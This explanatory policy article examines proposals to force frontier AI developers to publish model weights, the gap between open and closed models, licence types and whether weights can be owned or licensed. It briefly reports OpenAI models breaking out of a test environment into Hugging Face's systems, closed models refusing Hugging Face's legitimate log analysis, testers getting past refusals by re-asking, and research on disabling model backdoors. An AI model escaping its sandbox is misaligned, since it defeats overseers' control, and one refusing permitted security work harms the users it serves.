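# Compulsory release of frontier AI models under restrictive licences, and the dispute over regulatory capture

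## What does releasing a model's weights mean?

A release mandate is a proposed law that would require developers of the most capable AI models to publish them, so that anyone could download and run models that the companies now mostly rent out. Some critics expect AI safety rules to end in regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, rather than the public. A few of these critics want compulsory release instead. Under such a law, the material a company had to release would be mostly one very large set of numbers.

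### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns a user's text into numbers and puts them through many multiplications and additions to produce the next piece of its answer. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them automatically, nudging each one slightly, over and over, until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its largest model has 2.8 trillion weights. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), a little over half a byte per weight, and would fit on a hard disk from an ordinary shop.

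Running the released weights can require a data-centre server. The Dell pages of Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models, list only one compatible machine for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Most people who use a model of this size will therefore still rent it, but they can choose the provider. Willison found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $15 per million written.

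The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so a paying user sends text to computers that the developer or its partners control and receives text back. The developer can read the traffic, refuse a request, ban the customer, change the model overnight or retire it. Someone who holds the weights can use the model without the developer's involvement. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the advantages. The holder can run the model privately, sending no data back to its maker and paying only for computing power, and can train it further on their own material. No provider can alter or withdraw the copy. Researchers can examine the model's internal numbers directly, which certain kinds of safety research require, including some of AISI's own.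 A holder can also pass copies on, though the owner's terms may forbid it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, and the company turned to open models that it could run itself.

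The same independence makes a release impossible to recall. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with separate filtering programs (classifiers), block abusers and fix a safeguard when someone finds a flaw in it. These measures work because every request passes through machines the developer controls. After publication, the copies sit on disks the developer cannot reach, and it can do little more than take down the download page or publish a better version. The weights do retain the effects of training the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI describes this protection as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Sometimes reversing it is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking exercises, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

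Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter in favour of open weights that technology companies signed in July 2026, concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control". If a legislature came to regret a release mandate, repealing it would therefore help only with models that nobody had yet published.

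### Between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of models, sorts them by how much outsiders get:

| Epoch AI's label | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | No general access | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) |
| Hosted access, no API | Use through the developer's own site or app | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI) |
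| API access | Use from the customer's own software, through an interface the developer runs | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights, non-commercial | The weights, but not for business | Baichuan-7B (Baichuan) |
| Open weights, restricted use | The weights, with conditions on users or uses | Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind) |
| Open weights, unrestricted | The weights, for almost any use | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |

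The first three rows are closed models and the last three are open-weight models, a term for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the conditions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have models in both groups, so calling a company open or closed is somewhat imprecise, although both keep their strongest models closed.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than any in the table. It requires free use and modification, plus the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Someone with only the weights can run and modify a model but lacks the information needed to rebuild it. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling Kimi K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

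Many officials are less careful. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, criticises the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan for more or less equating the two terms. The three would rather drop the single scale of openness and consider eight components of an AI system separately: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational control and records, the applications built on top, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open independently of the rest, and opening one may serve a policy goal that opening another would harm. If they are right, a law that simply told companies to "open their models" would be too vague to obey. The drafters would have to name the components, and a law that named only the weights would not require companies to open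 the other seven.

### Two things called a licence

The word "licence" causes more trouble in this debate than "open" does, because people on all sides use it for two unrelated things.

In one sense, a licence is the owner's terms for using a model. Kimi K3 came with such a licence, written by Moonshot, the private company that owns the model. Willison quotes a clause that requires a business to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business sells access to models and its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Terms like these are best called a model licence. "Release under a restrictive licence" refers to this kind of licence, under which the public gets the weights and the owner keeps some say over who may use them and for what.

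The other is a government permit, meaning official permission to train or deploy a model at all. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) uses "licensing" in this sense when it describes OpenAI and Anthropic as long-standing proponents of safety regimes that in some cases include it. Nobel and colleagues do the same when they warn of licensing and certification schemes that open models could not satisfy. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to carry out monitoring and other duties after release, which they cannot do for copies they no longer control.

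A person can therefore consistently oppose a system of permits and support model licences. Someone who fears that permits would protect the largest companies may be happy for those companies to attach a licence to weights that the law has made them publish.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a mandate would change depends partly on how far the best published weights lag behind the best closed models. If the lag is a few months, compulsory release mostly gives the public similar capabilities a few months earlier, as long as someone keeps publishing strong models voluntarily.

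Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag, from May 2026, is four months. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the estimated lag grew to six months.

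The gap looks larger when the same analysis measures it in points. Open models were 8 points behind on average (with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11), which Epoch compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is probably a low estimate, and Epoch gives two reasons why it may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the index misses some of the real frontier.

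AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones only in hacking skills. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested internally from the first nine months of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short exercises in tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they lack active defenders.

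The gap seemed to be narrowing on AISI's tests, but on Epoch's general index it was widening slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. These results are compatible because they measure different abilities over different periods. Newer figures, though, make a steady narrowing harder to believe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the index in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about 7 months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

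A lag in months also doesn't show how much capabilities improved in that time, so a model can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI declined to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The Decoder reported that in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

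### July 2026

Kimi K3 also brought the dispute to a head. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, offered it first as a paid service, and published the weights on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the company claimed the model rivalled the top products of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the news unsettled investors.

It revived some old plans in Washington. Unnamed sources told Axios that officials had considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025. These included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a permit, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the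 White House on AI, blamed the new talk of bans on the leading closed laboratories, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Publicly, the administration defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by distillation, which means training its own model on the other's outputs (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese models, including open-weight ones (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

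The industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on 24 July, before the K3 weights did, and does not mention China or Moonshot. Its signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a common technique, but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

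Twenty-five organisations signed at once, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that each of the three would gain if Washington blocked makers of open models such as Moonshot. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied on 27 July in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

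Both camps have financial interests at stake. Axios observed that a company's business model partly predicts its position. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control, and both were preparing to list on the stock market. OpenAI's late signature fits this pattern less well, unless one considers that the company gave up little by signing.

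The threatened restrictions did not arrive that summer. After the outcry, the administration turned towards making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, citing a source, that in early August limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" from a new scheme for testing models before release.

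The letter's signatories defend the freedom to release weights, but the letter would not require anyone to release them. Google and OpenAI could therefore sign it and keep their best models closed. A release mandate would take away that option.

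## What have the proposals for compulsory release asked for?

Few people have specified what a release mandate should contain, and their proposals differ considerably. The most sweeping would require companies to publish their best models on the day they start selling them. Others would require release only of weaker models, or only by companies that had broken the law.

### Everything on sale, on launch day

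Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a one-sentence law under which any AI model that a company offers to the public "has to be released as open weights". Gold is a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky. He now builds AI infrastructure, a business that could plausibly gain from freely available weights. He published the letter on 12 September 2026, the same day that Dario Amodei, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked governments to require outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Gold thinks any rule of that kind will lead to regulatory capture, and asks Amodei to campaign for the open-weights law instead.

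Companies would have to publish a model's weights on the day they release it. Gold's examples are Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Models that a company keeps for research or internal use would be exempt, though governments could still get access to them.

Gold gives no threshold for his rule, although laws on frontier models usually apply only above some level of computing power, spending or revenue. Read literally, the rule covers a two-person start-up's spelling corrector as well as Astra. He is writing about the frontier companies and might well accept a threshold, but he lists compute thresholds among the rules that the big laboratories end up helping to write. He doesn't define "the public", so a model sold only to banks under private contracts might or might not count. He names no regulator or penalty. He also doesn't ask for a safety test before release, so a company that thought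 its model too dangerous to publish would have to keep it off the market. Gold expects his law to slow development, but he doesn't explain how.

*Part of a Solution*, a short, undated blog post by Will, who gives no surname, asks for less of the finished model and far more of the material behind it. Will wants every "statistical model" above a size still to be decided to be open source. Its makers would have to publish their code, host the training data, and disclose the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices a computer makes during training. Will objects to "data laundering", which seems to mean passing other people's work through a model until nobody can trace it. With the code, data and seed, a rival company, a government or a campaign group could repeat the training and check that the declared data produce the model's weights. If a copyright owner forced the removal of hosted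 data, the model would have to be taken down too. In return, companies would get stronger intellectual property protection, so that competitors could read a new training method or a film studio's archive but not copy it.

Will's list of what companies must publish does not include the weights, although the check only works if somebody has them to compare. If a company published only the items on the list, outsiders who wanted to run the model would have to repeat the whole training, which hardly anyone could afford at frontier scale. Nobel and colleagues' advice to consider each component of an AI system separately applies here, because "open source" sounds broader than "open weights", but a carelessly written statute requiring it could still leave the public without a usable model.

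### Weaker models instead

The most detailed proposal, *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), would let companies keep the weights of their best models private, but would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller relative of it as well. The laboratory would train this "analog" on the same data and with the same objectives, using the same or a closely matching design, and then refine it by distillation from the large model. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many weights as the large model, or 14 to 140 billion for a closed model the size of Kimi K3.

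The laboratory would publish the analog one to three months after deploying the large model, which leaves time for a security evaluation. Along with the weights, it would release a description of the model's design and training, a general account of the data, and the training or distillation scripts or equivalent documentation. Upadhyay and colleagues also suggest that regulators might require output filtering, though anyone with the weights could leave the filter out.

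Their argument depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones, so that outsiders could develop a fix on the analog and the laboratory could apply it to the large model. The main evidence concerns steering vectors. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list (the vector) to them can push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Oozeer, who also co-wrote the position paper, and colleagues found a vector that almost entirely disabled a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a model with half a billion weights. They then used a small translation network to convert the vector for two other models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 per cent to under 5. Vectors made specially for those models were at most two percentage points better. Across seven behaviours,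 including refusal and flattery, converted vectors usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of the specially made ones.

In a second study, Lee and colleagues moved seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights into one with 8 billion. The effects closely matched those of a vector made for the larger model.

These results are good, but they cover only small increases in model size. The largest increase tested was eightfold, whereas the mandate's size cap implies one of between 20 and 200 times. Lee and colleagues found that the numbers models use to represent words keep nearly the same geometry from 1 billion weights up to 70 billion. This makes larger jumps more plausible, but it measures resemblance between models rather than whether a safety fix still works. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that the research is young,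 yet they tell policymakers that such findings "reliably generalize" to frontier models.

Their cost estimate is also optimistic. They price an analog at $92,759, including $70,053 of computing time to train the model from scratch, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. But the estimate is for an analog with 8 billion weights, which would be too small to comply if the frontier model had more than 1.6 trillion. They also acknowledge that, with the same training data, cost should rise in proportion to size, which would put the analog at roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent of the cost of the large training run. They reply that the laboratory can reuse its data and training pipelines. That is true, but their estimate consists almost entirely of processor time, and reusing a pipeline saves little of it. A frontier company could probably still bear the cost, but it could be many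 times larger than they estimate.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that openness needn't hurt sales. They cite Meta's Llama models, which researchers used in more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies and which, they write, caused no measurable loss of revenue from Meta's paid service. The studies show that researchers will use open weights when they get them, but Llama is a poor test of the commercial risk because Meta was publishing its main models at the time, not small models related to a better one that it sold.

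The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, also wants laboratories to release models from below the frontier, but it wants those models to be capable enough to compete. Its memo *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, builds on the leading American laboratories' request to Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models without breaking competition law. In exchange for the exemption, a laboratory would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute's *New Policy Memo*, the newsletter announcing the plan, describes the laboratories as "obligated" to release, but a company could decline the exemption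 and publish nothing.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer are worried about China, and cite Hugging Face's figures for the year to February 2026, in which Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads and American ones for 36.5 per cent. American companies do publish weights, but too irregularly for businesses to plan around. With a regular supply, many hosting companies could offer the same American model, and competition would push its price down towards the cost of computing, as already happens with Chinese models. The memo also makes a security case. In 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

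The published versions would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer believe such models are possible but admit that the range is narrow. It could easily become narrower, because each time Chinese laboratories publish something better, an American release has to be more capable to compete, and a more capable model is harder to get past an evaluator. The laboratories also want the exemption to help stop others copying their models, but to get it they would have to publish models. That can appeal to them only if the published versions are clearly worse than the ones they are protecting.

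Congress may not have an antitrust exemption to offer in exchange for model weights. The laboratories say they need one because fear of antitrust law keeps them from cooperating. Just Security points to the lack of a coordinated response to Chinese distillation, even after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed information about it. Antitrust officials are unconvinced. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The department is reportedly considering updated guidance. If that reassured the laboratories, they would have little reason to release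 their weights in return for an exemption.

An exemption would help them more if it also covered agreements to slow development. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such agreements as output restrictions among competitors, and finds that existing statutory safe harbours offer only partial protection.

A mandate could also exclude the newest models by covering only those that companies have retired. A retired model may still handle some unusual task better than its replacement, and scientists can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. *Join the Movement to Open Sourcing Older AI Models. Transparency and Privacy*, a petition by the pseudonymous Vox Prime, asks for older models to become open source, though it is closer to an appeal than to a draft law. According to Gupta, Fuller and Speer, the leading laboratories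 hold back even their older models partly because they fear distillation.

### Release as a penalty

Alexander Hanff (2024), in *Fining Big Tech isn't working*, an opinion article for the technology site The Register, would apply compulsory release only to companies that broke the law by training language models on data scraped from the internet without consent or payment. Their models would pass into the public domain, which would remove the commercial advantage the companies had gained. Hanff objects to the environmental cost of the alternative, which is to make the companies delete the models, by analogy with the legal doctrine that courts should disregard illegally obtained evidence.

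This proposal has a clearer moral basis than the others, because the company loses something it should not have had. But release would not depend on what the model can do, so a dangerous model trained on stolen books would become public while a harmless one trained on licensed books stayed closed. People whose data the company took might also object that publication spreads a model built from their data instead of undoing the taking.

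### Who supports them

The trade has the backing of the Manhattan Institute, an established think tank. Four employees of Martian, an AI company, proposed the analog mandate in *Position*, which NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, listed among its 2025 posters. Acceptance there means that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but it does not amount to support from a government or a large laboratory. Gold, Hanff and Will each write as individuals. Gold more or less concedes that his idea needs a sponsor when he tells Amodei that nobody else could propose such a law and be taken seriously.

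The large coalition for open weights has not backed these proposals for compulsory release. The industry letter on Microsoft's page argues that open weights can strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership, but it does not call for a duty to publish them. People who worry more about the risks tend to ask when release is acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. The Manhattan Institute's independent evaluations would fit that approach fairly well, but Gold's launch-day rule would not.

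Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the full text, described it in *AI #179 Part 2* as a federal version of state laws that require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Under such requirements, companies would have to give the public or the government documents about their models, but would not have to release the weights.

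### The terms compared

| Proposal | Who must release | What | When | To whom | Licence terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Any company offering an AI model to the public | The model's weights | Launch day | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manhattan Institute | Laboratories that claim the antitrust safe harbour | Capable open-weight versions of their models | On a schedule, after independent evaluation | Anyone | Not stated in the memo's summary | Release is a condition of the safe harbour |
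| Upadhyay and colleagues | Laboratories that release a frontier model | An analog with 0.5–5% as many weights, plus documentation | 1–3 months after the large model | Anyone | Permissive, with limited clauses against misuse | Fines, suspended releases, public notices, audits |
| Hanff | Companies that trained models unlawfully | Those models | After a finding that the company broke the law | Anyone | None, since the models enter the public domain | Release is itself the penalty |
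| Will | Makers of models above a size not yet set | Code, training data and random seed | Not stated | Anyone | Open source, but rivals may not copy protected methods or data | Outsiders retrain the model to check; no penalty stated |

Only Upadhyay and colleagues describe enforcement in any detail. Under their proposal, compliance would be voluntary or subsidised in the first year and compulsory from the second. They would rely on the Export Control Reform Act in the United States and on the transparency rules of the AI Act in the EU. Laboratories would file standard reports, which a public body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could audit.

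Upadhyay and colleagues ask for a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, but would allow a ban on military or surveillance use. Neither licence contains such a ban, and adding one would make the licence restrictive, even if most researchers never noticed the difference. The Manhattan Institute's aims suggest permissive terms. Its memo reports that 81 per cent of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of American ones, and an American model with more conditions attached would start at a disadvantage. Hanff's remedy would leave the company with no copyright in the model, so it could not use a copyright licence to forbid any use.

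Gold does not specify a licence, and this omission matters most because his law covers the most valuable weights. "Open weights" can include weights that no business may use, as in Epoch AI's classification. Under that definition, Anthropic could comply by publishing Fable under a licence that forbids commercial use, so researchers would get the model but rival companies could not lawfully sell it. If the law required a permissive licence, any cloud company could offer Fable to Anthropic's customers on launch day without having paid to train it. Gold tells Amodei that the law would require "real sacrifice", which suggests he has something like a permissive licence in mind, but his wording allows either.

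## What could a restrictive licence forbid, and could it be enforced?

A legislature could fill the gap in Gold's proposal by drawing on many existing licences. Developers who voluntarily publish weights already attach conditions, which range from a requirement to keep the copyright notice to a ban on all commercial use.

### The licences in use

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence written for software. It gives every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license", provided they keep the legal notices and mark any files they change. The MIT licence is shorter and lets anyone who obtains a copy "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep the notice. Moonshot's licence for its 2025 model, Kimi K2, starts with the same wording but also requires very large businesses to display the model's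 name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, still lists it as "Permissive" despite the added condition, under the entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

According to the Manhattan Institute's figures, Chinese developers use permissive terms far more than American developers do. Those figures count releases, so an obscure model counts as much as a famous one. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that caused the most alarm in 2026, has moved away from permissive terms. Willison noticed that its developer no longer calls the licence "modified MIT".

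K3's licence is a community licence, a type that is free for most people but sets a limit on users or revenue. Meta's Llama licences are the best-known example. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta may refuse. Few companies are that big, and most of them compete with Meta.

Moonshot AI set its thresholds much lower. It requires "Kimi K3" to appear prominently in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their total revenue reaches 20 million dollars a year, even if none of it comes from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company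 that runs K3 for its own staff pays nothing, so in practice Moonshot charges mainly the companies that host models for others.

A non-commercial licence excludes businesses of any size. BestHub, a technology site, reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, describes the licence of its M2.7 model as "MIT-style" but allows free use only for purposes such as personal research and learning. Commercial users need written permission and must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Commercial use includes paid products and paid API access, so a charity that charged a small fee for a service built on M2.7 would probably need permission.

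Behavioural-use licences restrict what people may do with a model, but mostly not who may use it. The main family is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licenses. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids a list of uses, including "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a developer has no remote control over files on somebody else's disk.

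Some licences become permissive after a set time, an arrangement more familiar from software than from AI models. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB devised, lets a developer forbid competing commercial use of each version for up to four years, after which that version becomes open source. HashiCorp adopted these terms in 2023 for Terraform, its widely used tool for managing cloud servers.

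### A licence that a mandate might prescribe

These pieces fit together fairly easily on paper. A law could attach the following terms to every model it forced into the open:

1. Anyone may download the weights, run them, examine them, alter them and publish what they find. They may disable safeguards in order to test them.
2. Nobody may sell access to the model, or to a version made from it, without the developer's agreement.
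3. Nobody may use the model to break into computers without the owner's consent, to develop weapons that could kill large numbers of people, or to make sexual images of real people without their consent.
4. Anyone who passes on a copy must pass on these terms and keep a record of who received it.
5. Two years after release, the restrictions lapse and Apache 2.0 applies.

The inspection clause allows safety research. Explicit permission is useful because a cautious university may otherwise forbid its staff to tamper with a model's safeguards. But it also makes the misuse clause harder to enforce, since a researcher and a criminal may both disable the safeguards and differ only in what they do afterwards.

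The ban on commercial hosting protects the developer's income but removes the price competition among hosts that Gupta, Fuller and Speer want. It would also weaken the inspection clause, because most researchers would have to rent a model the size of Kimi K3 from a host, and no host could rent it to them without the developer's agreement. The right to inspect would then be usable mainly by institutions with their own expensive hardware. An exception for hosts that serve researchers would help, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Alternatively, the law could oblige developers to license hosts at a reasonable price, but a regulator would then have to set prices.

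The list of misuses overlaps heavily with criminal law. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. It would mostly deter companies with legal departments, which were the smallest worry. The clause could still be useful against a business that sells an unpleasant but not clearly illegal service. The main danger in drafting it is making it too broad. Read literally, the RAIL ban on medical advice covers a hospital that uses a model to explain test results to patients. The hacking clause above allows attacks made with the owner's consent, so that defenders can attack their own systems.

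Record-keeping would help investigators trace a copy, but it would sacrifice anonymous access and public archives and mirrors. It also fits poorly with the first clause. If anyone can download the weights from the developer's page without giving a name, a person who wants to avoid the records can get them there. For the rule to have much effect, the developer would have to register every download, which would make the release much less open.

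The length of the delay determines how much competition the law eventually produces. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years, so a model that became free for business use after two years would probably face newer free models that were much better. A six-month delay would give competitors a more useful model but cost the developer correspondingly more. Lifting the misuse clause after two years would also carry a risk, because the model could still help with a weapon as much as before, though the clause may offer little protection by then if other models have overtaken it. If the legislature kept the misuse list for ever, the final licence would not be permissive.

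### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise let the owner prevent. For software, the owner's power comes from copyright, which protects the code that programmers write. Anyone who copies that code outside the terms of the licence infringes. It is far from clear that copyright protects model weights in the same way.

American copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn protection. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. Training set K3's weights automatically, so nobody at Moonshot chose any of them. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley conclude in "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions" that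 weights are largely uncopyrightable, which leaves it uncertain whether a developer has any copyright in them to license.

Developers can reply that people select the training data, design the model, choose what to reward and correct the results over many rounds, and that copyright has long protected photographs even though the camera records the image. An important weakness in this comparison is that a photographer's choices of pose and light are visible in the picture, whereas a developer's choices affect the weights through a process that no person can follow number by number. A court might protect the full set of weights as a creative selection, but a company would be unwise to count on it.

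A developer could more easily enforce a licence on the components around the weights. Nobel and colleagues separate an AI system into parts, and the source code and documentation written by people are ordinary copyrighted works. But that licence would not bind someone who took only the weights and wrote their own program to run them.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and American courts have disagreed in two closely similar cases. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory on disc under terms that barred commercial use, and a buyer put the listings, which had no copyright protection, online for money. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms as an ordinary contract. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the song-lyrics site Genius, which did not own the lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service.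 The appeals court in New York rejected the claim because federal copyright law displaces state contract claims that merely recreate a right to stop copying. Courts could therefore enforce or reject a ban on hosting a model. Henderson and Lemley think the trend in the courts favours the *Genius* result, and that clauses against competition would be less likely to be enforced than clauses against misuse.

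Even a valid contract binds only those who agreed to it. The judge in *ProCD* remarked that someone who found the disc on the street would not be bound by the licence inside. Much the same applies to model weights on file-sharing networks. Someone who accepted the licence and then uploaded the weights may have breached it, but the thousands who download that copy never agreed to it. Copyright would bind them too, if it covered the weights.

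The remedies for breaching a licence are also weak. Contract law mainly compensates for loss, and a company that gives its weights away will struggle to show what it lost when a stranger used them to write phishing emails. Lost hosting fees are easier to calculate. Private enforcement of a mandated licence would therefore probably protect the developer's revenue better than it would protect the public. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures forbid harmful uses of AI directly, which seems right for a release mandate. If Congress is already writing a statute that prescribes licence terms, it can make the important ones binding on everyone, whether or not they accepted the licence and whether or not copyright covers weights.

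### Finding a breach

A licensor has to detect a breach before it can sue. Commercial hosting is the easiest breach to find, because a host has to advertise. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison could count the companies selling it by looking at a marketplace.

A hosting clause also makes hosts easier for governments to regulate. Before K3, an American cloud company could download a Moonshot model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit this, because downloading a model might count as an exempt transfer of information. A company that has signed a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, so sanctions, or a Commerce Department rule that lets officials block transactions with firms from adversary countries, would apply more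 clearly. A mandate with a hosting clause would also make domestic hosts easier to regulate, because it would produce a list of contracts showing who was running each model commercially.

Breaches are harder to find when a company builds the model into a product under another name. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, treats the coding tool Cursor as an unresolved case. Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5, whose licence required a prominent label from companies with monthly revenue above 20 million dollars. Cursor's annual revenue reportedly passed a billion dollars in November 2025, or about 83 million a month. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Licences like Kimi K2's cover "derivative works", which would seem to include such a model. But in copyright law a derivative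 work has to borrow protected expression from the original, so the doubt about whether anyone can own weights applies here too. Cursor was also a prominent company with many curious users, and a smaller firm could do the same for years without anyone outside knowing.

Private misuse is close to undetectable from the developer's side, because a downloaded model sends nothing home.

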